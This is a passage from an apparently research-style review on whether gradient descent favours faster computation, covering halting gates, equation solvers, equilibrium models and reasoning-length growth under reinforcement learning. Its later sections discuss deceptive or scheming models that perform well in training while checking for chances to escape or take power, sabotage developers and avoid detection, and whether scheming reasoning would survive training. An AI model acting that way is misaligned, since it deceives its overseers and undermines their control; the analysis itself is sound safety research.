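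The result is less clear at 140 million parameters, where raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 shortened the computation but increased the loss after eight steps from 1.204 to 1.215.

Wu and colleagues attribute the long computation to feedback between the gate and the steps, which a strong prior counters by keeping enough weight on the early steps. A native speed pressure could have been present but weaker than this feedback. The losses at each step during the first 1,500 updates would help test this, because they would show whether the gate moved towards later steps before those steps were any better.

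Strengthening the prior did not make the early steps of the mixture models useful, as one would expect if no single state receives training. On a second collection of text, the two losses differed in the same way at two to four steps, but at one step a stronger prior helped with both. That check used one run of each kind.

A very strong prior also removes most of the adaptation. With β at 1.0, the 140M gate gave almost every token the same number of steps. With β at 0.1 the number varied, and Wu and colleagues shuffled the step counts among the tokens to test whether this variation helped. The loss rose from 1.220 to 1.229, so the gate had learned something about which tokens needed more computation. But it gave the most steps to the tokens with the highest loss, while tokens with intermediate loss gained the most from extra steps. Graves's network, by contrast, used no extra steps on digits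 it could not predict.

### ACT with seven ponder costs

Wu and colleagues also trained 140M models with ACT, at seven values of the ponder cost τ. With no tolerance in the exit rule (ε = 0), the models ran 7.99 steps at τ = 0.0001, 7.35 at 0.01 and 7.38 at 0.03. At τ = 0.1 they ran only 1.90 steps, and with a tolerance of 0.05 they ran exactly 1 for every token. None of these values of τ produced a model that settled at a moderate number of steps.

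A model trained to run exactly three steps had a loss of 1.224 bits per byte, compared with 1.206 for the ACT model at a τ of 0.03. If a token is about four bytes long, this difference adds roughly 0.05 to the training loss per token, while running 4.4 fewer steps would reduce the ponder cost by about 0.13. The sum of training loss and ponder cost would therefore have been lower with three steps, but training did not lead the ACT model to this shorter computation.

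Only one run used this value of τ. Still, it suggests that long computations in networks trained without a time penalty are weak evidence that training favors them, since ACT can also miss a shorter solution that the objective clearly rewards.

### What a batch runs

A server usually writes many texts at once and computes the next token of each in a single pass. In the simplest arrangement, the pass continues until every token in it has stopped. If one token in ten runs all eight steps, independently of the others, 97 percent of passes with 32 tokens include at least one such token. This is why the 370M per-step model averaged 2.83 steps per token but 4.40 per pass. It was about 1.6 times as fast as with all eight steps, but would have been about 2.3 times as fast if every token had run for 2.83 steps.

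The wait also removed most of the per-step model's advantage over the model without a gate. With both at 2.83 steps, the per-step model's loss was 0.022 lower. When the model without a gate ran for 4.40 steps, the number the batch actually needed, the difference was 0.001.

Better scheduling can avoid much of the wait. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) give a stopped token's place in the batch to a token from another text. This works because every step uses the same weights. On the smaller Ouro model, it produced 32 to 53 percent more text per second than running all four steps, reaching 96 to 99 percent of the speed they estimated was available. A simpler scheduler by Mishra and colleagues needed 823 passes through the loop for tokens that averaged 2.25 steps. Running all four steps would have needed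 1,020 passes, and an ideal schedule would have needed 574.

The average number of steps can also track running time closely. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* estimates that cutting the smaller Ouro model's average from 4 steps to 2.53 on one benchmark made it 1.58 times as fast, in proportion to the drop in steps. But cutting a small arithmetic network's average from 6 steps to 1.26 made it only 1.36 times as fast, because the loop was a smaller part of the total work.

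Stopping a token early can also affect the tokens after it. A transformer stores vectors, called keys and values, for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Ouro stores a separate set for every step, so a token that stops after step 2 has none for later tokens to use at step 3. According to Mishra and colleagues, this is why Ouro's released code keeps computing after a token has exited. They instead reuse the keys and values from the exit step, which reduced computation by up to 30 percent with about the same accuracy. In the 370M model by Wu and colleagues, leaving out the missing keys and values made the loss 0.035 higher than that of the model without a gate, while reusing the last ones made it 0.020 lower.

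The number of steps a batch runs depends on the scheduler and on which texts share the batch. Neither affects the gradient in these experiments, so the number of steps run per token is better evidence of what training favours. Supporting a claim about saved time or energy also requires the number of steps the batch runs.

### What a study has to report

Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the predicted steps, the steps run per token, the steps run per batch, the exit threshold, the batch size and how the model fills in missing keys and values. They also recommend comparing the model with one trained for a single fixed number of steps. Their own per-step models matched fixed-step models at three steps with 370 and 770 million parameters, but did not clearly beat them at any size.

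A study that claims training itself reduced computation should also apply the same exit rule to the network early and late in training, and show that the steps run per token fell without an increase in loss. It should report the loss at each step, because if the later steps became worse, that alone could explain why the gate learned to halt before them. It should also report the gate's starting value, the weight decay on it, and every part of the objective that depends on the halting distribution, including a uniform prior.

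The study should repeat the measurement at several thresholds. In the earlier example, where the average falls from 4 to 2.4, the step count falls from four to one under a 50 percent rule but rises from four to eight under a 90 percent rule. This would show that the halting distribution had spread out, but not that training had made the network faster.

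## Equation solvers, equilibrium models and the length of written reasoning

A halting gate's starting value, its exit rule and the feedback between it and the steps it controls can all hide how much computation training itself favours. Three other kinds of system vary their computation without such a gate, and none needs a penalty on computation to train. Neural differential equations and deep equilibrium models run a numerical solver until its answer is accurate enough. Language models that write out their reasoning stop when they produce a special token.

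### Neural differential equations

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) replaced a residual network's layer-by-layer corrections with an equation, dh/dt = f(h, t), in which a neural network f gives the rate at which the state h changes. The input sets the initial state, and the state at a fixed later time gives the output. On handwritten digits, this network had an error rate of 0.42 percent, compared with 0.41 percent for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

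A solver approximates the final state by moving forward in short time intervals and evaluating f several times in each. An adaptive solver also estimates its error, shortening the interval when the error exceeds a tolerance set by the user and lengthening it when the error is small. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (Kelly, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error of a method of order m over an interval of length h by c·h^(m+1), where c depends on how sharply the state's path bends. With a fourth-order method, a path whose c is 32 times as large needs intervals half as long, and so twice as many evaluations of f.

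When the loss depends only on the final state, two versions of f that take every input to the same final state have the same loss, even if one follows a straight path and the other follows a curved path that needs far more evaluations.

Chen and colleagues found that the number of evaluations rose throughout training, and presumed that the model was becoming more complex. The number also rose in *Neural Differential Equations for Single Image Super-resolution* (2020), which trained such a network to sharpen photographs. By the end of training, the network took 50 to 80 evaluations. The photographs that needed the most evaluations were those on which an ordinary network gained most from extra layers, so the number partly reflected the difficulty of the image.

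The rise in the number of evaluations does not by itself show that training favours slow solutions. If f starts with small outputs, the state hardly moves and the solver needs few evaluations, so the number can hardly fall. The state must then move to fit the data, which can take more evaluations. Comparing the rise with what the task required would be more informative.

Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Neural ODE*, studied networks that turn complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. They give an example in which a network with straight paths and one with wildly fluctuating paths fit the data equally well. To favour straight paths, they penalised the squared velocity of the state, added up along the path, which they compare to kinetic energy. They also penalised the squared size of the velocity's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the velocity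 changes when the state changes slightly. Training time fell from 68.5 to 24.4 hours on handwritten digits, with the same fit, and from 91.3 to 31.8 hours on small photographs, with a slightly worse one. Some of the saving came from a simpler solver with fixed steps, which was unstable without the penalties.

Kelly and colleagues wanted to penalise the number of evaluations, but a whole number has no gradient, so like Graves they had to find a substitute. They penalised a higher derivative of the path, which largely determines how long the solver's intervals can be. The table compares the penalties on handwritten digits, using an adaptive solver throughout. Lower bits per dimension mean a better fit.

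| Penalty | Evaluations after training | Bits per dimension | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 1.033 | 35.8 hours |
| Finlay and colleagues | 104 | 1.049 | 22.9 hours |
| Kelly and colleagues | 92 | 1.039 | 54.7 hours |

The penalty on the higher derivative cut the evaluations from 281 to 90 on the records of intensive-care patients and raised the loss by 8 percent. The penalised networks fit slightly worse in these experiments, so the extra evaluations may have made the unpenalised networks a little more accurate. But Kelly and colleagues also trained a network on a very simple task, turning a number z into z + z³. The network learned the same function with and without the penalty, but its path was needlessly complicated without it.

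The rise therefore looks like a side effect of fitting the data. The updates that improve the final state also bend the path, and the loss does not penalise the bends. If gradient descent had any tendency of its own towards faster solutions, it was too weak to remove them. The faster networks were not noticeably better on new data, so a preference for speed would not have helped generalisation much here.

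### Deep equilibrium models

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) introduced networks that, like a looped transformer, apply the same block repeatedly, but in principle without a step limit. The output is a fixed point, a state z* that the block f leaves unchanged for the input x:

z* = f(z*, x).

*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) explains that the simplest way to find the fixed point is to apply f repeatedly until two successive states differ by less than a set tolerance. In practice, designers use solvers that need fewer iterations.

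*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations this takes depends on the input and on how quickly f brings different states together. For example, a network could have a single number as its state and f(z, x) = sz + wx, where training adjusts s and w. Each application of f then multiplies the distance to the fixed point by s. Reducing that distance a thousandfold takes 10 applications if s is 0.5, 66 if s is 0.9 and 688 if s is 0.99.

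According to *Efficient Training of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023), the gradient of the loss depends only on the fixed point, not on the iterations that led to it. The number of iterations still rose gradually during training in the original experiments. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) report that a model can need more than three times as many iterations by the end of training. They interpret this as a tendency to learn "deeper" networks.

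In the one-number network, the same rise can occur without any preference for depth. The network's fixed point is wx/(1 − s), so with x = 1, w = 1 and s = 0.5, the output is 2. If the target is 4, doubling w would reach it, and the solver would still need only 10 applications. But at these starting values, a small change in s moves the output twice as much as the same change in w, so gradient descent mostly changes s. With very small updates, it ends at about w = 1.08 and s = 0.73, where the solver needs 22 applications. If the target were 1 instead, s would fall to 0.21 and the solver would need only 5 applications.

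In this example, whether the computation gets longer or shorter depends on whether the output has to grow or shrink. Large networks may lengthen their computation because they start with small weights and have to become more sensitive to their inputs, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Bai and colleagues added a penalty on the squared size of the Jacobian at the fixed point, which would be s² in the one-number network. The next table shows how many times the solver evaluated f with and without the penalty.

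| Task | Evaluations, no penalty | Evaluations, with penalty | Score, no penalty | Score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text (perplexity) | 30 | 12 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| Small photographs | 17 | 6 | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| Large photographs, smaller model | 27 | 14 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| Large photographs, larger model | 30 | 15 | 77.5% | 76.8% |

The penalised models learned a different computation that settled sooner, rather than just dropping idle iterations at the end. When Bai and colleagues stopped the unpenalised models early, the text model's perplexity rose to 29.2 after 12 evaluations, and the accuracy of the model for small photographs fell to 89.1 percent after 6.

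All four scores got slightly worse, so the fast and slow solutions did not perform equally well. They came closer to equal in a network with only 200 parameters. That network learned almost the same fixed points with and without the penalty, but without the penalty f was much steeper and the solver took longer to settle. As in the Sudoku experiments, training without a penalty did not find the faster of two nearly equivalent solutions.

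Weight decay did not work as a substitute for the penalty in the equilibrium model for text. Even a very small decay failed to help, and the model broke down after 50,000 updates. Earlier work on neural differential equations had found weight decay useful for limiting the number of evaluations.

### When a language model ends its answer

A language model writes one token at a time and stops when it produces an end-of-answer token. Each token takes another pass through the network, so the probability of the end token works much like the output of a halting gate. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this text largely determines how much they compute.

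Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer. The two-step calculation from the introduction also applies here, with the average rewards for stopping and for continuing in place of the two losses. If the two averages are equal, the reward gives the model no incentive to choose one over the other.

A cap on the number of tokens acts as a penalty on computation, even when the reward has no term for length. Suppose the model would be right 80 percent of the time whether it stopped or continued, but 5 percent of the continuations hit the cap and receive no reward. The average reward is then 0.80 for stopping and 0.76 for continuing, so training favours stopping.

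### Growth without a length penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with rewards only for correct answers and for following a set format. Its responses grew steadily longer over 10,400 updates, while its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek raised the cap on response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old cap had probably been limiting length, and at least some of the extra reasoning was useful.

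Some of the growth in response length may come from how training averages the loss over tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning method, divides each answer's loss by its length. Each token, including the end token, counts for 1/100 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only 1/1,000 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages the shorter mistake ten times as strongly per token. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that, as a result, training only on correct answers tends to shorten responses, while training only on wrong ones tends to lengthen them.

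To see which effect was stronger, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with and without this division. Responses grew in both cases as the reward rose, but they kept growing after the reward began to level off only when the division was used. Without it, wrong answers on the test problems became much shorter. So part of the growth accompanied solving more problems, and part was a side effect of the averaging. Liu and colleagues show the comparison as curves and do not measure the size of either part. When they removed this division, they also removed a second one, by the spread of the rewards. The length bias is probably widespread, because they found the same division in five open-source implementations of another common training method.

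*Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports on training a trillion-parameter model, comes closer to a test at equal reward. It tracked the length of responses to simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. The responses kept getting longer, though accuracy could not improve. The model also used all the available tokens, whether the cap was 16,000 or 32,000.

*Ring-Zero* explains this by the fact that its loss gives every token equal weight, so long answers receive more credit in total. But according to the derivation by Liu and colleagues, equal weight per token makes the update follow the expected reward, which has no slope when short and long answers earn the same reward. It seems more likely that training on hard questions taught the model to write at length, and that this carried over to easy ones. Whatever the cause, if training noticeably favored speed, it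 should have shortened these responses in particular.

### Responses that became shorter

Responses can also get shorter without a length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained models to look up information and answer questions, using three versions of the reward. None rewarded or penalized length, but responses became shorter early in training with all three. At the end of training, about 1 percent of responses still hit the 8,192-token cap with the two versions that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. With the version that gave credit only for exact matches, 10 to 36 percent did, depending on the run.

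The paper suggests that the cap caused the shortening, as the calculation above would predict. In every run, the share of responses that hit the cap rose and fell almost exactly with the share that had no valid answer. The models saved tokens mainly by searching less often, not by reasoning more briefly.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) deliberately uses the same effect by making several problems share one token budget. With four problems, if needless reasoning on one uses up the tokens for another answer that had an 80 percent chance of being right, the expected reward falls by 0.2. Useful reasoning keeps its value. Caps may also explain some of the savings that other researchers credit to explicit length penalties. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that most of these methods train with a much shorter limit than the original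 model had, for example 4,000 tokens.

The most extreme drop is in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026). With ordinary GRPO and no length penalty, the average response shrank to almost nothing as the model learned to answer questions about audio without writing any reasoning. With the paper's own reward, which is based on written grading criteria, and still no length penalty, responses grew without limit, so the direction of the change depended on what was rewarded.

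The collapse is the closest any of these language models came to native speed pressure, but it may have other causes. GRPO's division by length favours short answers among the correct ones. Reasoning may also have helped little with questions about audio while adding opportunities for mistakes. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter responses were more often correct early in training, and that this link weakened later. Its runs included a length penalty, but if shorter answers to a single question are also more often correct, a reward for accuracy alone would at first shorten answers. Repeating the audio experiment without the division by length would show how much that division contributed to the collapse.

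## What halting shows about a speed prior in gradient descent

The argument from the introduction, that a preference for speed in training may discourage deceptive models, depends on how much extra computation deception takes.

### The speed argument against deceptive models

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that a preference for speed would count against deceptive models. It compares a deceptive model with a non-deceptive one that performs equally well. Both have to compute how to do the task. The deceptive model has a different aim, so it also has to determine that doing the task is the best way to serve that aim for now, and this extra step requires more computation.

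In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith divides a deceptive model's extra work into three parts. The model has to decide to do well in training for the sake of something later. It has to keep checking whether it could now escape or take power. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith thinks the decision is fairly easy, while the checking could be hard if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Sabotage probably takes the most work, but a deceptive model doesn't have to do it.

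A deceptive model may also have an advantage in simplicity, because many goals, including very simple ones, would give it a reason to do well in training. In Carlsmith's rough comparison, if a model can perform 10,000 operations in sequence and uses ten to decide to do well in training, the decision takes 0.1 percent of its computation. A simpler goal might save 0.0001 percent of its parameters. He concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but that both could be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training.

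The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them requires a common unit. In the speed prior from the introduction, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program's length, so 0.1 percent more running time counts as only about 0.0014 bits. Making the goal one bit shorter would have about 700 times that effect. A ponder cost is much stronger because training applies it to every example, while a program's length counts only once. With τ at 0.001, ten extra steps add 0.01 to the loss on each example, which over a million examples is equivalent to about 14,000 bits. The argument is therefore much stronger for a penalty that developers add to the loss than for the original speed prior.

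### Fast deceptive models

A deceptive model can be nearly as fast as an honest one. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from 2022, compares two designs for a deceptive model. The slow one stores only its own goal and works out on every input what its developers want. The fast one also stores the developers' goal, and pursues it until a built-in test indicates that training is over. An honest model stores only the developers' goal and needs no test, so it is slightly simpler than the fast deceptive model, and faster only by the time the test takes to run.

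Hubinger points out that a model with memory can look up the developers' goal instead of deriving it again. Carlsmith adds that a stored conclusion takes up space, which makes the model less simple. Gradient descent might also keep a stored instruction to do well in training and remove the goal that led to it.

Another of Hubinger's objections concerns models that solve problems by searching for a suitable algorithm while they run. The fastest way to search is to stop at an algorithm that is easy to find, which is probably a simple one, rather than to look for the fastest algorithm. Hubinger expects simple algorithms to be deceptive more often. A speed prior on the whole model could therefore favour simple algorithms inside it.

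A language model that reasons in writing would have to use tokens to decide to deceive. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post from 2025, guesses that these extra tokens don't matter for models like R1-Zero. Suppose such a model started each answer with a short passage of scheming. The post gives a 75 percent chance that as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received would not remove the passage, even with a mild length penalty.

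This is a forecast, but GRPO's design makes it plausible. The advantages of the answers to each problem sum to zero, so if every answer starts with the same passage, the updates to that passage cancel, apart from the effect of dividing by length. Training can discourage the passage directly only if the model sometimes leaves it out.

### Adding a speed prior or already having one

Much of this debate is about whether developers should add a preference for speed. Hubinger thinks this would probably make models safer but might also make them less capable. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* accepts that deceptive models are slower, but argues that training models to use less computation would hurt their performance too much to be practical.

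The experiments on halting suggest that this view is too pessimistic about mild penalties. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, a small penalty on computation removed a third of the steps without reducing accuracy, and penalties on equation solvers and equilibrium models usually did little harm to performance. None of these experiments tested whether a penalty would remove deceptive reasoning.

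Whether gradient descent already has a speed prior is a separate question, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways speed could matter. First, extra reasoning may use computation that the task needs, which would make the model perform worse, so training would discourage it through the ordinary loss. Second, gradient descent may favour speed even when performance is the same, which would be native speed pressure. The second possibility matters most for a model with computation to spare, because extra reasoning then barely hurts its performance.

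### The claim that training minimises depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) argue in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* that gradient descent favours shallow solutions. They measured how early in an image classifier the classes become easy to tell apart. For each layer, they calculated the average output for every class and assigned each training image to the class with the nearest average. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a small share of the images, such as 2 percent.

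On a standard set of small photographs, every network with eight or more hidden layers classified almost all the training images correctly by this rule from the eighth layer onwards. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, effective depth also hardly changed with the number of layers, but it did change with the difficulty of the task. In a ten-layer network trained on digits, giving 2 percent of the images random labels raised the effective depth from 5 to 10.

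This is evidence against the idea that networks always spread their computation across all available layers. But it does not show that training favors the faster of two solutions with equal loss. In these networks, the classes kept moving further apart in the later layers, which can lower the loss even when the nearest-average rule already makes no mistakes. Galanti and colleagues also note that the effective depth they found is not necessarily the lowest possible.

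They used weight decay throughout, and their hypothesis includes it as a condition. Weight decay can favour using either few layers or many. Suppose several layers can each add part of a correction of size 1. If a single weight determines each part, four layers that add 0.25 each have a total squared weight of 0.25, while one layer that makes the whole correction has 1, so decay favours spreading the correction across layers. If each part is the product of three weights, the totals are 4.8 for four layers and 3 for one, so decay favours using one layer.

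The finding also contrasts with Csordás and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models, in which a deeper model seemed to do the same kind of computation in smaller steps. Either of two differences might explain the contrast. The image classifiers had no residual connections, so each layer had to transform its whole input, while a transformer layer can make a small addition to its input. The image classifiers could also fit their training data almost perfectly, whereas language models can nearly always improve their predictions a little.

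The architecture may also be responsible for effects that people attribute to gradient descent. *Bias of SGD or the Architecture* (2024) compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones that fit the same data. Adding layers affected accuracy on new data similarly in both, so the paper attributes the effect of depth mainly to the architecture. It did not measure effective depth, but its method could test the claim by Galanti and colleagues. If randomly sampled networks also separate the classes at an early layer, gradient descent is not needed to explain the result.

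### Rival causes of shorter computation

Halting networks allow a more direct test because the experimenter can record when they stop. But the number of steps can fall for several reasons. The table shows what effect each would have once every step has the same loss, and how to check for it.

| Cause | Effect when all steps have the same loss | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute charge | The number of steps falls | Set the charge to zero |
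| Losses on early steps | No further push, though early answers have already improved | Train only on the output at the chosen step |
| Early steps are easier to learn | No push at first, but feedback can favour the step the gate already prefers | Train the later steps first |
| Gate's starting value | The number of steps stays near its starting value | Compare shallow and deep starts |
| Weight decay on the gate | An ordinary gate moves to about two steps, from above or below | Switch off the decay |
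| One solution is a simpler function | The network moves to the simpler solution, whether fast or slow | Make the slow solution simpler |
| Native speed pressure | The number of steps falls from every starting point | See whether the fall remains after all the other checks |

Simplicity and speed are easy to confuse, but they can conflict. Hubinger gives the example of predicting how spheres move in a box. The simplest rule checks every pair of spheres for a collision, which takes 4,950 checks for 100 spheres. If each sphere in the training data has six neighbours and collides only with them, a faster rule needs only 300 checks, but it has to keep track of which spheres are neighbours, and it fails once the spheres mix. A network that learned the faster rule would show a preference for speed over simplicity. If the fast solution is also the simpler one, learning it could reflect either preference.

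### The case against native speed pressure

No experiment described so far passes all the checks in the table, but together the results make a strong native speed pressure unlikely. Shorter solutions that worked about equally well existed for the Sudoku networks, the recurrent networks that detected waves, and the differential equation that turned z into z + z³. In each case, training with a penalty found a shorter solution than training without one. These systems control their computation in very different ways, and the last has no halting gate, so a flaw in one type of gate can't explain all three results.

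Any pressure that training itself put on the Sudoku networks to compute less was probably weaker than the penalty of 0.001 per step. Even with a penalty that large, cutting 0.1 percent of an 18-step computation would improve the objective by only 0.000018. Carlsmith's argument would then depend on training being sensitive to a difference that small.

The apparent counterexamples, such as the recurrent network that skipped half its video frames and the audio model that stopped writing out its reasoning, all have other plausible explanations.

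When the losses are equal, the gate's gradient also does not push it towards halting sooner. Random variation between training examples does not do so either, at least in the two-step network. This noise changes the gate's logit by amounts proportional to p(1 − p), so the gate moves more slowly as p approaches 0 or 1. A gate that starts at one half is equally likely to drift towards either step.

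### Indirect pressures towards short computations

The equation for the gate does not describe how the rest of the network learns. Short computations may have an advantage in that learning, even if gradient descent does not favour speed itself.

Gradient descent may favor short paths through a network because it can learn them first. Suppose the output is a + bcd, where a is a direct connection and b, c and d are the weights along a path through three layers. The target is 1, and either path could produce it alone. If all four weights start at 0.1, the gradient on a is 100 times as large as the gradient on each of the others. With very small updates, the direct connection eventually produces nearly the whole output, and the longer path contributes about 0.1 percent. The short path's advantage depends on the starting weights. If they all start above 1 and the target is higher still, the longer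 path gets the larger gradients.

A speed prior could work against deception early in training if doing the task directly takes fewer layers than first deriving a reason to do it. But the pressure disappears once the loss is low, so it would not remove deceptive reasoning that developed later and did not affect performance.

Long loops can also make training unstable. Suppose a loop multiplies its state by w at each step, and the state starts at 1 and should end at 1. Setting w to 1 solves the task for any number of steps n. With the loss ½(w^n − 1)², the curvature at this solution is n². Plain gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate times the curvature is below 2, which allows at most four steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 14 at 0.01. With more steps, the updates overshoot and the loss stays higher, which could push a learned halting gate toward shorter computations.

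This mechanism would favor faster networks even without a penalty for computation. Fojo and colleagues found that long loops made training unstable, but their experiments do not show whether this mechanism was the cause. The effect should be weaker in networks that limit the size of their state, and equilibrium models became slower during training. Varying the learning rate would show whether the effect matters in practice.

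### From halting gates to fixed networks

Most networks have no halting gate, and as one commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out, networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. Removing deceptive reasoning from an ordinary transformer would therefore save no time. It would free some of the network's capacity, but that lowers the loss only if the network can use the capacity to do its task better.

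A speed prior in a fixed network would have to favour computations that need fewer layers in sequence, which a halting gate does not measure directly. As Carlsmith notes, a network might also do some of the deceptive reasoning in parallel with the task. The reasoning would then use part of the network's width without lengthening the sequence.

Even in a looped network, a step is a large unit of computation. One step of the smaller Ouro model runs 24 layers. In Carlsmith's example, ten operations take about one layer, so the decision to deceive could easily fit within a step. A penalty on the number of steps would discourage that decision only if it made the whole computation need another step.

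Hubinger also distinguishes speed priors that count the longest computation on any input from those that count the average. A fixed number of layers limits only the longest computation, so a model may have many more layers than it needs for easy inputs. A compute penalty in a halting network also discourages unnecessary steps on those inputs. Experiments with such a penalty are therefore weak evidence about what a limit on depth alone would do.

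The experiments are also limited by their tasks. A network that solves Sudoku or adds binary numbers has no hidden aim, so they test only whether training removes idle computation. Deceptive reasoning might be easier to remove than idle computation if it interferes with the task, or harder if the model uses the same reasoning to do the task well.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would use a task with two known solutions that are equally accurate and equally simple but take different numbers of steps. For example, each input could give one of 32 positions as a starting point, along with two tables. The first lists where one move leads from each position, and the second lists where two moves lead. The network must find where eight moves lead, which takes eight lookups in the first table or four in the second. Both solutions repeat the same operation, and swapping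 the order of the tables between runs would keep their order from favoring either solution.

The experimenter would first train a looped network with equal losses on steps 4 and 8, until both steps gave equally good answers. The experimenter would then change entries in the first table to see whether the network uses the long solution at step 8 or just carries forward its answer from step 4. In either case, the network could stop at step 4 without losing accuracy.

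Next, the experimenter would add a gate that chooses between steps 4 and 8, with no compute penalty, entropy bonus or prior. On each example, the rest of the network would train only on the output at the chosen step, while the gate's gradient would use the losses at both steps, as in the two-step calculation from the introduction. Replacing 10 percent of the training answers with random wrong ones would raise the lowest possible expected loss to about 0.67 at both steps. Training would therefore continue to produce updates, and neither step would have a built-in advantage.

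Half of the networks would start with a 90 percent probability of stopping at step 4, for an average of 4.4 steps. The other half would start with a 10 percent probability, for an average of 7.6 steps. Each group would include runs with and without weight decay on the gate, at both a high and a low learning rate.

The possible causes would then lead to different results. If only the starting value mattered, the two groups would stay where they began. Weight decay would pull both towards six steps, because this gate chooses between only two stopping times. Feedback between the gate and the steps would drive the groups apart, towards four and eight. Native speed pressure would move both towards four, even without weight decay. If both groups moved towards four only at the high learning rate, unstable long loops would be the likely cause.

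Adding a tiny penalty per step in some runs would show how weak a pressure toward fewer steps the experiment could detect. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0001 per step, a gate that starts at six expected steps should reach about 5.1 after 100,000 updates, if the losses stay equal. The experiment might therefore detect a pressure ten times weaker than the penalty in the Sudoku experiment.

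The experiment would need many runs, however. When Sapunov turned off halting and trained three Sudoku networks only on the output of the eighteenth step, they solved 44.9, 52.0 and 63.4 percent of the puzzles, even though they differed only in their random starting points. The experimenter would also have to report the losses at steps 4 and 8 throughout training, since even a small difference between them could move the gate.

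The same task could test networks without a gate. An experimenter could scramble the second table so that a network learns to use the first, then restore the second table and continue training with a loss only on the final output. Changing entries in each table would show whether the network had switched to the shorter solution. Another group of networks would start with the shorter solution, to check whether they switched to the longer one just as often.
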